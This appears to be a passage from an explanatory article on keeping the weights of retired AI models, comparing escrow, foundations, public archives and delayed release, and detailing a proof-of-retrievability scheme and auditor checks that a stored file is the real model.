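| Custodian | Yearly cost | Secrecy | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow agent | Probably a few thousand dollars | High | Ends if the agent fails or the fees stop |
| Public archive | Little beyond staff and security | Depends on the law and the government | Possibly centuries |
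| Foundation | About $1 million for a small expert staff | High if well run | Depends on its endowment and board |
| Delayed open release | Almost nothing | None after release | Very high for popular models |

*Escrow* means leaving the files with a neutral company, the escrow agent, that hands them over when a stated event occurs, such as a bankruptcy. Businesses already use it for software they depend on. The agent needs only an encrypted copy, so the developer gives up very little secrecy. But the contract must name someone to receive the files, and the agent has no reason to maintain the software or test whether the model still runs.

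A foundation could do that work. Anima Labs and another group, Upward Spiral, have offered to help form one. Tessera and Janus argue that the foundation could take over the hosting and the legal liability, which would protect the developer from the risks of keeping old models available. If it earned 3% a year after inflation, it would need about $33 million to spend $1 million a year forever. That is less than the $40 million that Anthropic would spend in one year under Bostrom and Shulman's 0.1% rule. The board could still change its mind, so the foundation's founding documents would have to restrict what it may sell, release or delete.

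A public archive might last longest. Many countries already require publishers to deposit books with a national library, and a parliament could extend that duty to models and close access for several decades. Developers would probably resist, since a government archive would hold every company's trade secrets. The archive would also attract thieves, and some people would not want a government to have the models.

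Delayed open release, which xAI has used for its old Grok models, costs the least. Häggström's objection applies to it more than to any other option, because a developer can't recall the weights if it discovers a danger after release.

The best arrangement for a closed model is probably for the developer to place an encrypted copy in escrow now, name a foundation to receive it, and divide the key among trustees who work for neither organization. The foundation could publish the weights later, once the model's abilities were common among newer public models.

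### Proving that a file still exists

Outsiders can't see whether a sealed archive still holds a model, so some advocates want developers to regularly publish proof that they still have the files. They compare this to anaesthesia, which people trust because it has a long public record of working. Future AI systems could also read these proofs, which might make them more willing to believe the developer's other promises.

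The method is called *proof of retrievability*, and cryptographers have studied it since 2007. One simple version, for a 4-terabyte model, works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the file and adds about 1% of redundant data, so that any 99% of the result is enough to restore the whole. It then cuts the result into roughly a billion pieces of 4,000 bytes.
2. It computes a 32-byte checksum for each piece, then a checksum for each pair of checksums, and so on. After 30 rounds a single checksum remains. This is the file's fingerprint, and the developer enters it in a public register.
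3. Every month, a public source of random numbers selects 460 pieces. The developer can't predict which ones.
4. The developer publishes those pieces, with the 30 neighbouring checksums that link each one to the fingerprint. The whole answer is about 2.3 megabytes.
5. Anyone can repeat the calculation from each piece upwards. If the result equals the registered fingerprint, the developer had the right piece.

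Anyone who reads the answer sees only encrypted fragments and cannot learn anything about the weights from them. More advanced versions replace the fragments with a short mathematical proof.

The number 460 comes from a simple calculation. If a fraction *f* of the pieces is missing, the chance that *c* random challenges all miss the gap is

*(1 − f)ᶜ*

For *f* = 0.01 and *c* = 460, this is about 1%. A developer that had lost more than 1% of the pieces might be unable to restore the file. It would fail a monthly test at least 99% of the time, and its chance of passing two in a row would be at most about 1 in 10,000.

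If the file is stored in Amazon's archive as separate 64-megabyte objects, answering 460 challenges requires retrieving at most 29 gigabytes. That costs 59 cents at the standard rate, or about $7 a year if done monthly. An offline vault could use the same method if someone carried the challenges in and the answers out, perhaps once a year to limit the exposure.

The proof doesn't show how many copies exist or whether they can still be decrypted. The developer could hold one copy and claim three, unless it encrypts each copy differently and registers them separately. It could also pass every test after losing the decryption key, because the challenges involve only the encrypted file. The trustees would have to confirm separately that they still have their shares of the key.

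The proposal has a more basic gap, which its author admits. A developer could register a file containing only zeros, keep it for decades and pass every test, because the fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since registration, but not that it was ever a model.

Closing this gap requires an auditor with access to the developer's systems, though the weights would not have to leave the developer's building. The auditor could load the weights on a machine the developer can't control remotely, ask the model a set of unpredictable questions, and compare its scores for possible next tokens with those of the public service. If the scores match apart from normal rounding differences, the auditor would then watch the developer encrypt the same file and would compute the fingerprint independently.

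The best time to check a stored model file is while the model is still in public use. After the model is retired, an auditor can compare the file only with old prompts and answers. The output checks that Karvonen and colleagues tested might still work then, but only if someone saved reliable records. Developers could make later audits easier by registering a fingerprint of the file on the day of release, even if no auditor is available yet to check it.

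Some outside evaluators already have much of the access they would need to check stored weights. In October 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups to work inside the company. Neither arrangement is known to include certifying stored weights, which would probably take an evaluator a few days per model.
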